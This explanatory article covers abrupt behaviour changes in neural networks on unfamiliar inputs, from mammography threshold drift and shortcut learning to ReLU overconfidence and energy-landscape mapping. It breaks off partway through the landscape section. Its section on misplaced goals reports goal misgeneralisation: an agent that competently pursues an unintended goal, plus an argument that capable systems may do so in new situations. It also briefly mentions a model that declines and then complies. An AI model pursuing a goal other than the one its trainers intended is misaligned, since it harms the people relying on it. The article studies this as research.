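# Sudden behavioural shifts in neural networks on novel inputs, and what energy-landscape analysis can explain

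## What a novel input is and what counts as a sudden change

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using example data. A trained network usually handles new examples well if they resemble its training examples. If they do not, its output can change abruptly, often with no sign that anything has gone wrong. Researchers have tried several ways of explaining and predicting these changes, including one from chemistry. Chemists often map a molecule's energy as a landscape of valleys and passes, and the same kind of map can be made of a network's errors.

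A well-documented case comes from breast screening in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 screening sites in 2023, so its results did not affect anyone's care. The system scores each woman's X-ray images, and a threshold on that score determines which women it flags for further tests. The team had set the threshold using images from 2016. In an earlier test on 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016, the system flagged 6.5% of them, while the first human reader flagged 5.5%. After about two weeks in London, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers there recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

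The system was still about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The scores had kept their order but shifted relative to the threshold. When the team moved the threshold, the two rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. These figures are rough, because the mix of women varied a good deal from week to week and the London data included only 73 cancers detected by screening. The human readers' results also shifted, so the images were probably not the only thing that had changed since 2016.

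### From input to answer

How can a system keep its ranking and still raise twice as many alarms? A network is a function, which one can write as

$$z = f_\theta(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input as a list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel), $\theta$ is the set of all the weights, and $z$ is the output. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, where the loss measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. Engineers then usually freeze the weights and release the network, so the function stays the same and only $x$ varies.

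In a network that sorts inputs into classes, $z$ contains one number per class. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and a higher one favours its class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The answer is normally the class with the largest probability. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used this formula in a network that identifies which of three American hospital systems took a chest X-ray: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, or a network in Indiana. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for one image are 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 in that order. Softmax gives 51%, 46% and 3%, so the answer is NIH. If the first logit falls by 0.15, the probabilities become 47%, 50%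 and 3%, and the answer becomes Mount Sinai. Someone who reads only the answer sees a complete change, although no probability has moved by as much as four percentage points.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one, so a network without a class for "none of these" must divide all the probability among the classes it has, even when the picture fits none of them.

For a yes-or-no question such as "recall this woman?", a single score and a threshold are enough. If every score rises a little, the order stays the same but more cases cross the threshold, as in the London data. A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. Software picks a token using the softmax probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result.

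### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

The training distribution is the population of inputs that the training examples come from, including how often each kind of input and each correct answer occurs. Developers generally test a network on examples held back from the same population. Good test results are therefore evidence that the network will do well on more inputs of that kind, but much weaker evidence about other inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data, either in its content or in how its features occur together.

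The boundary of a training distribution is rarely sharp, and it may not match the range of conditions a system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the conditions the makers designed the detector for. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may not have learned it if it appears in only a handful of training images. Both signs can be unfamiliar to the network, but the makers could have excluded only the Chinese one by limiting where people drive the car.

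An input can be novel because its content was absent from training. A detector trained on European signs has no output for a Chinese sign, so softmax will spread its probability over the European ones. New content can also leave the correct behaviour undetermined. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then meets a worktop with a vase on it. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being bad, harmless or even desirable, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

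An input can be novel because it combines familiar features in a new way. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use as a test bed, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained network collected it about 95% of the time. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the character jumped past it and continued to the right-hand wall, clearing gaps and dodging enemies as competently as before. Every object on the screen was familiar, but the coin had never appeared away from that wall during training.

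The same thing happened with the chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images that Zech and colleagues collected, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Their network for identifying the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from either place. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, where the link between hospital and disease did not hold.

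To check this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled data. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence for the shortcut, although the team could not rule out other differences between hospitals. Three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals showed a significant drop. The other two involved Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a moderate drop there could have gone unnoticed.

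With **degraded input**, the scene may be ordinary, but the sensor delivers a poor version of it because of blur, glare, fog or a dirty lens. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the American road-safety regulator's inquiry into nine crashes, one fatal, of Tesla cars running the company's camera-based driver assistance. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect the conditions impairing its view or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026 and has not yet concluded whether there is a defect.

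Statisticians instead distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the right answers. Hodge and colleagues call it covariate shift when the frequencies of inputs, $p(x)$, change while the right answer for each input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Their example is a network that learned from daytime photographs and then works at night, and most degraded input also fits this description. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change because somebody has redefined a category. A network can then be wrong on an entirely familiar input, and no check on how unusual the input looks would reveal the error.

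### Four things that people call sudden

A sudden shift is a large change in a network's output or behaviour that follows from a small change in its input or conditions. But writers use "sudden" for several different events, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

The most literal case of a sudden change is when a slight shift in a single input produces a different answer, as in the softmax example above. A changed label can also cause problems in later parts of a larger system. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the official US investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, lists the labels an Uber test car gave to a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and was never "pedestrian".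 Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the safety operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause of the crash. The labels came from software that combined radar, laser and camera data, so the crash is poor evidence about how any one network behaves, though it does show what unstable labels can lead to.

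"Sudden" can also describe a change in average accuracy over many inputs as conditions get worse. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argued that accuracy declines gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of people. That argument concerned an earlier generation of networks, and a gradual decline in the average is compatible with abrupt changes in individual answers. Suppose a thousand photographs grow steadily foggier, and each loses its correct label at one exact density of fog. Although each label changes abruptly, average accuracy falls smoothly if those densities are spread widely and collapses only if they lie close together.

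Comparisons between hospitals provide even less evidence about abruptness, because they measure accuracy at only two points. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on external data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more in AUC. The review shows how common these losses are, but not whether accuracy would have fallen gradually or suddenly if someone had altered the images step by step.

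Plotting a system's behaviour against time can also mislead. A clinic can replace a scanner in a day, so the behaviour appears to change abruptly, though it might change gradually when plotted against the change in the images themselves. Within one manufacturer's equipment, Kelly and colleagues found that the system flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. The University of Glasgow describes a study of 55,000 Scottish screening cases in which the performance of a different product, Mia, depended on the mammography machines and the software running on them. Tuning Mia to the local equipment restored its expected performance, and O'Shea (2026), in *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload*, reports that a later version could raise cancer detection by 10%.

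A language model's behaviour can also change partway through a response. For example, the model may begin by declining a request and then comply a sentence later. The weights stay fixed during the response, but the input changes as each new token is added to it, and one unlikely token can lead to a quite different continuation. Here one would measure the position in the text at which the behaviour changes.

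Finally, a network's behaviour can change suddenly during training. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, sometimes after a long stretch with no visible progress, becomes accurate on examples it was not trained on. Because the weights change throughout grokking and the test inputs can stay the same, it does not show how a released network with fixed weights responds to unfamiliar inputs.

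### Weight space and input space

Thinking in terms of weight space and input space makes it easier to remember how grokking differs from the other three. Weight space is the space of all possible settings of a network's weights, and each point is a complete network. Input space is the space of all possible inputs, and each point is one image or one text. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, so even with one brightness value per pixel the input space has 50,176 dimensions. The type of network they used has roughly seven million weights, so its weight space has roughly seven million dimensions.

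```
                WEIGHT SPACE                   INPUT SPACE

TRAINING        the network moves,             the same training
                step by step                   examples come round again

AFTER RELEASE   the network stays              new inputs arrive,
                at one point                   some far from the examples
```

Most landscape research maps the loss over weight space. When a released network's weights are fixed, fog changes its input but does not push the model into a different valley of that landscape. A high ridge between two valleys in weight space shows that one trained network is hard to turn into another by small adjustments to its weights, but by itself it does not show how much fog it takes to change an answer.

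The two spaces are connected because the loss is an average over a particular set of examples. If foggy photographs replace clear ones, the loss surface changes shape while the network stays at the same point. That point may have been the bottom of a valley for the clear photographs and may now be partway up a slope. Whether the old surface contains any hint of the new one's shape is a harder question than the landscape vocabulary makes it seem.

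The distinction also affects how to investigate a jump. Jumps in training can be studied by saving copies of the network along the way and comparing them. Copies of a released network are all identical, so the inputs and outputs have to be examined instead. Some systems keep learning after release or receive regular updates, so both columns of the diagram can change at once. The London system's behaviour changed without new weights or new images because its operators changed the threshold, a single number outside both spaces.

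## Why a trained network can change its answer abruptly

If a network with fixed weights changes its answer abruptly as the input changes, the cause must be the shape of its function over input space or the way people turn its output into an answer. The second alone is often enough to explain the change.

### A gradual score and an all-or-nothing answer

Suppose a network chooses between answers A and B, and a single number $x$, such as the density of fog in a photograph, describes the input. Let $d$ be the logit for A minus the logit for B, and suppose that

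$$d = 10(1 - x)$$

With only two classes, the softmax formula simplifies to

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

| $x$ | $d$ | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.88 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.62 | A |
| 1.05 | −0.5 | 0.38 | B |
| 1.2 | −2 | 0.12 | B |
| 3 | −20 | 0.000000002 | B |

The logit difference is a straight line and the probability is a smooth curve, but the answer switches abruptly at $x = 1$, where B becomes the more probable class. The points where the top two classes tie form the decision boundary.

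The factor of 10 determines how far before the switch $p_A$ starts to fall noticeably. Here $p_A$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as $x$ rises from 0.78 to 1.22. With a factor of 1 the same fall would take ten times the distance, and with a factor of 100 it would take a tenth, but the answer would still switch at $x = 1$. If the slope is steep enough, a network can go from a high probability for A to a high probability for B between two video frames that look the same to a person.

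If every training example had $x$ between 0 and 2, the input in the bottom row, $x = 3$, would be OOD, yet the network is more certain there than on any input within that range. The line continues past the data, where no training example could have corrected it. Researchers disagree about how often real networks do this.

### Steep slopes in many dimensions

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe what follows from this. For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. While the same units stay on, all the layers together amount to one linear formula,

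$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ is a table of slopes and $a$ is a list of constants. When a unit switches on or off the slopes change, but the output does not jump. Input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one formula in each. Such a function is piecewise linear.

Training data determine where the slopes change. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve hidden units to reproduce the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Each unit can add at most one bend. With 5 training points, the network used 10 bends and had an error of 0.399. With 150, it used 12 and had an error of 0.052, so the extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. The training data don't determine where the network bends outside their range.

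A slope that looks harmless for one pixel can be steep for a whole image. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, begin with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values. If each value can change by up to $\epsilon$, the score can change by as much as

$$\epsilon \left(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|\right)$$

which is $n\epsilon$ times the average size of a weight. The chest X-rays in the study by Zech and colleagues had 50,176 pixels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every weight has size 0.01 and every pixel changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which few people would notice. The score can then change by about 5, enough to take the probability of an answer from 92% to 8%.

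The change is that large only if every pixel moves in the direction set by the sign of its weight. If the pixels moved up or down at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.02, or 224 times smaller. That factor is the square root of the number of pixels. The survey cites a proof that, for linear and quadratic classifiers, robustness to random changes exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor that also grows with this square root.

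An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered in a coordinated way, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that a network gives a different answer. In one of the survey's illustrations, a network correctly labels a photograph of a peacock but labels an identical-looking altered copy a scorpion. Bastounis and colleagues say that experiments suggest this weakness affects almost any image and every convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. Steep directions therefore exist near almost every image, but this does not show how often ordinary new inputs differ from familiar ones along such a direction. Fog and blur also change many pixels together, but nobody has tailored those changes to the network's weights, so their effect probably lies between that of random noise and that of a deliberate attack.

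In a network with many layers, the slopes can multiply. Each layer of a ReLU network can stretch a change in its input by some maximum factor, and the steepness of the whole network cannot exceed the product of these factors. Ten layers that each stretch a change by a factor of at most 2 could together stretch it by a factor of up to 1,024. This is an upper limit, and a trained network may be much flatter. Engineers can lower the limit by keeping the weights small, although in some settings this makes the network less accurate.

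The geometry of high-dimensional spaces also puts many inputs near a boundary. For example, points might be spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with the northern half in class A and the southern half in class B. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$, including the square of its height above the equator. With 50,176 dimensions, at least 99.5% of the points lie within 0.07 of the equator, so even a perfect classifier would change its answer after a small step from most of them. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so these figures are not an estimate for photographs.

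### Shortcuts and misplaced goals

A network can also fail without any steep slopes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that matched the right answer in training but is not the one its developers intended. The network that predicted pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital had learned a shortcut. If the shortcut and the intended feature both fit the training examples, training may favour whichever is easier to learn. When the shortcut stops matching the right answer, the network goes on using it, and its accuracy can fall at once even if its output varies smoothly with the pixels.

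The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is the best-known example from reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the weights to earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

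The team called the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable on new inputs but its behaviour fits a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. They distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour, whether or not the network represents a goal internally.

The experimenters made the end wall passable to test which goal best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "go right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The training method also produced a critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The part that chooses moves and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different shortcuts from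 the same rewards.

In a maze version, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training was consistent with either colour or shape being what mattered, and networks that fit the training data equally well can resolve such ambiguities differently.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. Even the original agent's behaviour depended somewhat on the coin, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

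To tell a capable agent with the wrong goal from an incapable one, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely it was, given an agent's recorded path, that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following an arbitrary program. In a small grid world, this probability was 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 7% for one that had only memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

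Like the comparisons between hospitals, the main comparison in the coin experiment covers only two conditions: coins at the wall and coins in random places. It is good evidence that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal, but it does not show how far a coin must move before the agent misses it.

A network far from its training data may still be competent enough to do harm on purpose, though some people hope it won't be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a network can behave intelligently only by using parts that were active during training. In a forum thread called *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one participant agreed, but replied that those parts could still be directed at a different goal on new inputs. CoinRun supports this reply, because moving the coin did not change the gaps or the enemies, so the agent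 could still use the jumping skills it had learned in training.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the argument with a proof that if two substantially different goals fit the training situations, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in new situations. The proof does not establish how often this happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method meant to reduce the problem and includes a useful check on whether agents remain competent. In one game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and no test level had more than three chests within reach. Agents that carried more than three keys had more than they could use, but were evidently still good at collecting them.

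Language models learn shortcuts too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early example in DeepMind's Gopher, which had learned to generate questions about the values of unknown quantities before working out an expression, but also generated a redundant question when there were no unknowns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models had come to associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and did worse when a structure appeared with a different topic. The results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on the dataset in question. The researchers also did not test reasoning models.

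*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from realistic questions about pictures and tested 15 models that handle both images and text. Even the best models often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped with unfamiliar patterns but reduced the models' overall performance. Newer models may do better.

Shortcuts can also make a network lose abilities. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied language-model agents after training meant to defend them against attacks. Some lost basic abilities, and some failed at the first step of a task, before receiving any outside material that could contain an attack. The training had changed their weights, but the failures occurred afterwards, when the weights were fixed.

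### Growing certainty far from the data

The straight line in the fog example made the network almost certain at $x = 3$. Hein and colleagues proved that nearly all ReLU classifiers also become almost certain eventually if all the values of an input $x$ are multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the input outwards along a ray.

Because there are finitely many regions and a straight line cannot leave one and return to it, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. There the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, so the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The probability of the leading class $k$ is

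$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(\alpha g_j + c_j)}}$$

where $g_j$ is the positive rate at which its lead over class $j$ grows and $c_j$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ increases, every exponential term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.

The team also measured how far an input has to move before a network reaches 99.9% confidence. They generated 10,000 random-noise images for each of four networks and looked for the smallest $\alpha$ that produced that confidence. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN).

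Most of these enlarged inputs have some pixels brighter than a valid image allows, so the theorem does not directly apply to real images. But when the team forced the values back into the permitted range, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs.

Ordinary unfamiliar images had a milder effect. The digit network's average confidence was 99% on new digits, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 80% on house numbers. Confidence fell in each case but stayed well above 10%, the appropriate level for a network with no information about which of ten classes was correct.

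### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, challenged the idea that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. They proposed that if inputs have many dimensions, outputs usually drift towards one constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant, the optimal constant solution, is the output that would minimise the training loss if a network had to give the same output for every input:

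$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for training example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For a network trained to predict a number with squared error, the constant is the average of the training answers.

The team tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) for text, and three different loss functions. Some of the changes from the training data were natural, such as sketches in place of photographs, and others were artificial, such as blur. To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier's average score was 0.5 if it could not tell them apart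 and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant.

Measurements inside the networks suggested that the weights respond strongly to patterns common in the training data, and that unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well. The signals from unfamiliar inputs therefore weaken from layer to layer, leaving mostly the constants that each layer adds. When the experimenters removed the signal at a late layer, those constants alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

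The evidence is broad but has weaknesses. For the text dataset, the team kept only unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this probably made the drift look stronger. The distances are also averages, which can hide a minority of confident errors.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift toward a constant output. Adversarial digits moved outputs away from the constant, and so did adding impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image, to photographs of faces. The network estimating age from these photographs gave higher ages as the noise increased. The team suspects that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, this shortcut overrode the drift.

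### How both results can hold

Hein's and Kang's groups mean different things by "far from the data". Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that Hein's proof magnifies an input without limit, whereas most experiments use unfamiliar images with normal brightness. Kang's mathematical analysis also considers only inputs of limited size.

Pearce and colleagues summarise the behaviour of a classifier with $K$ classes in a simplified formula:

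$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-s\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)}}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the signal in the last hidden layer, and $c$ measures how well its pattern matches the best-fitting class, with 1 for a perfect match. The formula assumes an idealised arrangement of the classes that trained networks only approximate. With ten classes and invented values, it gives:

| Input | $s$ | $c$ | Confidence |
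|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 10 | 0.9 | 99.96% |
| Unfamiliar image | 5 | 0.5 | 70% |
| The same unfamiliar image, magnified four times | 20 | 0.5 | 99.996% |

An unfamiliar image produces a weaker signal and matches the known patterns less well, so the network becomes less confident, as Kang found. Multiplying the image's pixel values by a large factor strengthens the signal without improving the match, and confidence rises again, as Hein proved.

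To test whether networks filter out unfamiliar patterns, Pearce and colleagues trained one on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence had digit-like features.

They also estimated why confidence sometimes fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The average AUC was 88.4%, 11.6 points short of perfect. They attributed 4.2 of these points to unfamiliar images landing in regions of high confidence, and 7.4 to familiar and unfamiliar images producing the same signals in the last hidden layer. For ordinary images, the second problem therefore seems to matter more. But keeping brightness within the normal range does not guarantee low confidence, since Hein's noise images still received high confidence after the team had forced them back into that range.

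The contrast is starker for networks that output an unrestricted number. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output of simple ReLU networks quickly becomes a straight line in every direction from the origin. The output of networks using GELU, a smoother unit common in transformers, can also keep growing. Rocha and colleagues trained one on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and at $x = 200$ it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, levelled off at 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

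Rocha and colleagues accept both Hein's and Kang's results and attribute the difference partly to normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, support part of this explanation. They proved that in an infinitely wide network trained in the standard way, a single normalisation layer keeps the average output bounded, however far away the input is. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In their experiments with ordinary-sized networks, outputs continued the last trend in the data without the layer, but soon levelled off with it.

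A bounded output can still be confident, because a logit gap of 20 already means near-certainty. Kang's team also found that signals weakened similarly in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation layers cannot fully explain the drift in image classifiers.

How far an input is from the training data also depends on how engineers encode it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses a network trained on one cycle of a sine wave. If the network receives the raw number $x$, the next cycle is outside the range it was trained on. If it receives $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead, the next cycle gives the same circle of points as the first, so the network only has to interpolate between familiar values. This works because whoever chose the encoding already knew that the pattern repeats.

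Neither kind of behaviour is necessarily abrupt. Along one of Hein's rays, the leading class eventually stops changing, so a network can give a wrong answer that is both stable and highly confident. If the probabilities drift towards equality, small differences decide which class ranks first. The reported answer could then flip repeatedly while the probabilities hardly move. If many inputs reach that state together, average accuracy could fall sharply, as it did with the foggy photographs.

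A gradual drift can also cause a useful sudden change. Kang's team trained a network to predict the reward for each action. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so naming a class was worthwhile only if it had more than an 80% chance of being right. With ten equally common classes, the optimal constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As images became noisier, the network's predictions drifted towards these values, and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

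A network's fallback therefore depends on its training, and it is not always safe. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong number because it arouses less suspicion. Language models behave similarly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared models whose later training differed only in how it treated questions unfamiliar to them. When given new unfamiliar questions, the models defaulted to the kind of response they had learned to give to those examples.

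## How chemists map an energy landscape, and how the method carries over to neural networks

Researchers have generally used the landscape method to map how a network's loss on a fixed set of training examples changes with its weights, whereas the previous section held the weights fixed and varied the input. Chemists developed the method to explain how molecules change shape, and molecules are easier to picture than networks.

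### A molecule with two stable shapes

*Energy landscapes for machine learning* (Ballard, Das and colleagues, 2017) uses a cluster of three atoms with two stable shapes, an equilateral triangle and a straight line. In units of the energy that binds a single pair of atoms, the triangle has an energy of −2.185 and the line −2.219, so the line is slightly more stable.

The three distances between the atoms determine the cluster's shape and its potential energy. The energy landscape is a map in which each point represents a shape and the height at that point represents its energy. Each stable shape is a minimum, where any small change in shape raises the energy. A minimum's basin is the set of points from which steepest descent leads to it.

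To get from the triangle to the line, the cluster has to go through shapes with higher energy. The easiest route crosses the ridge between the two basins at its lowest point, which chemists call a transition state. The barrier is the difference in energy between a minimum and the lowest transition state leading out of it. It is slightly higher from the line than from the triangle, because the line has lower energy.

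The slope of the energy is zero at both a minimum and a transition state (a pass between minima), so chemists tell them apart by curvature. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the energy, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum, all the eigenvalues are positive. At a transition state, exactly one is negative, so the energy falls both ways along one line and rises along every line perpendicular to it. If two were negative, a path could go around that point at lower energy. The high points on the lowest-energy path between two minima are therefore all transition states, according to the Murrell–Laidler theorem.

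Heat keeps the atoms moving, and occasionally it carries the cluster over the pass. The rate is roughly

$$\text{rate} = A\,e^{-b/k_B T}$$

where $b$ is the barrier, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. $A$ depends on the curvatures at the minimum and at the pass. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the pass is 0.5 above the line. When $k_BT$ is 0.05, the exponential is about 1 in 22,000. Halving the temperature makes it about 1 in 490 million. A cold cluster can therefore keep one shape for a very long time and then change quickly to the other. Nothing plays the part of heat in a released network with frozen weights.

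### From atoms to weights

Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*, set out how the terms translate:

| Molecule | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Potential energy | Training loss |
| Positions of the atoms | Weights |
| Stable shape | Weights that no small change improves |
| Most stable shape | Weights with the lowest loss |
| Temperature | A fictitious number, $T$ |

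For a classifier, the loss is typically

$$E(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} \ln p_{c(d)} + \lambda |W|^2$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights, $N$ is the number of training examples and $p_{c(d)}$ is the softmax probability that the network gives to the right answer for example $d$. The first term is small if the network gives the right answers high probabilities. The second, the regularisation term, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

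The search algorithms don't require the variables to be atomic positions. In *Energy Landscapes for Digital Alchemy*, Morgan and Glotzer (2019) treated two parameters from the formula for the forces between particles as extra coordinates, and the searches ran without modification. For a cluster of five particles, they found 6,760 minima with the parameters free to vary and 458,977 with them fixed at one pair of values. Most of the minima found with fixed parameters disappear when the parameters can vary, because a small change in the forces lowers the energy. Likewise, a minimum in weight space is a minimum only for one fixed set of training examples.

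Neural networks have no physical temperature, so $T$ is just a setting. It is used twice below, first to control a search and later to compare minima, and the two values need not match. Rates of crossing also have no physical meaning for networks, but Niroomand and colleagues suggest using them to measure how hard it is to turn one trained network into another.

### Finding the minima

The method builds its map in stages:

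| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Basin-hopping | The loss function and some starting weights | A list of low minima |
| Nudged elastic band | Two minima | Rough guesses at the passes between them |
| Eigenvector-following | One rough guess | An exact transition state |
| Descent on both sides | A transition state | The two minima that it joins |
| Repetition | Everything found so far | A network of minima and transition states |

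Ordinary training goes downhill from a random start and keeps whatever it reaches. Basin-hopping keeps going. It starts by moving downhill to a minimum, then changes all the weights at random and goes downhill again, usually to a different minimum. If the new minimum has a lower loss, the search continues from there. If its loss is higher by $\Delta$, the search moves there with probability

$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

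and otherwise returns to the old minimum. With $T = 0.01$, the search accepts a rise of 0.02 about 14% of the time and a rise of 0.05 less than 1% of the time. Occasional uphill moves let it leave a region where every neighbouring minimum is worse. If $T$ is too low the search gets stuck, and if it is too high the search wanders without concentrating on good solutions.

Wales and Doye, in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, describe this as walking on a simplified landscape. Every point takes the height of the minimum at the bottom of its basin,

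$$\tilde{E}(X) = \min\{E(X)\}$$

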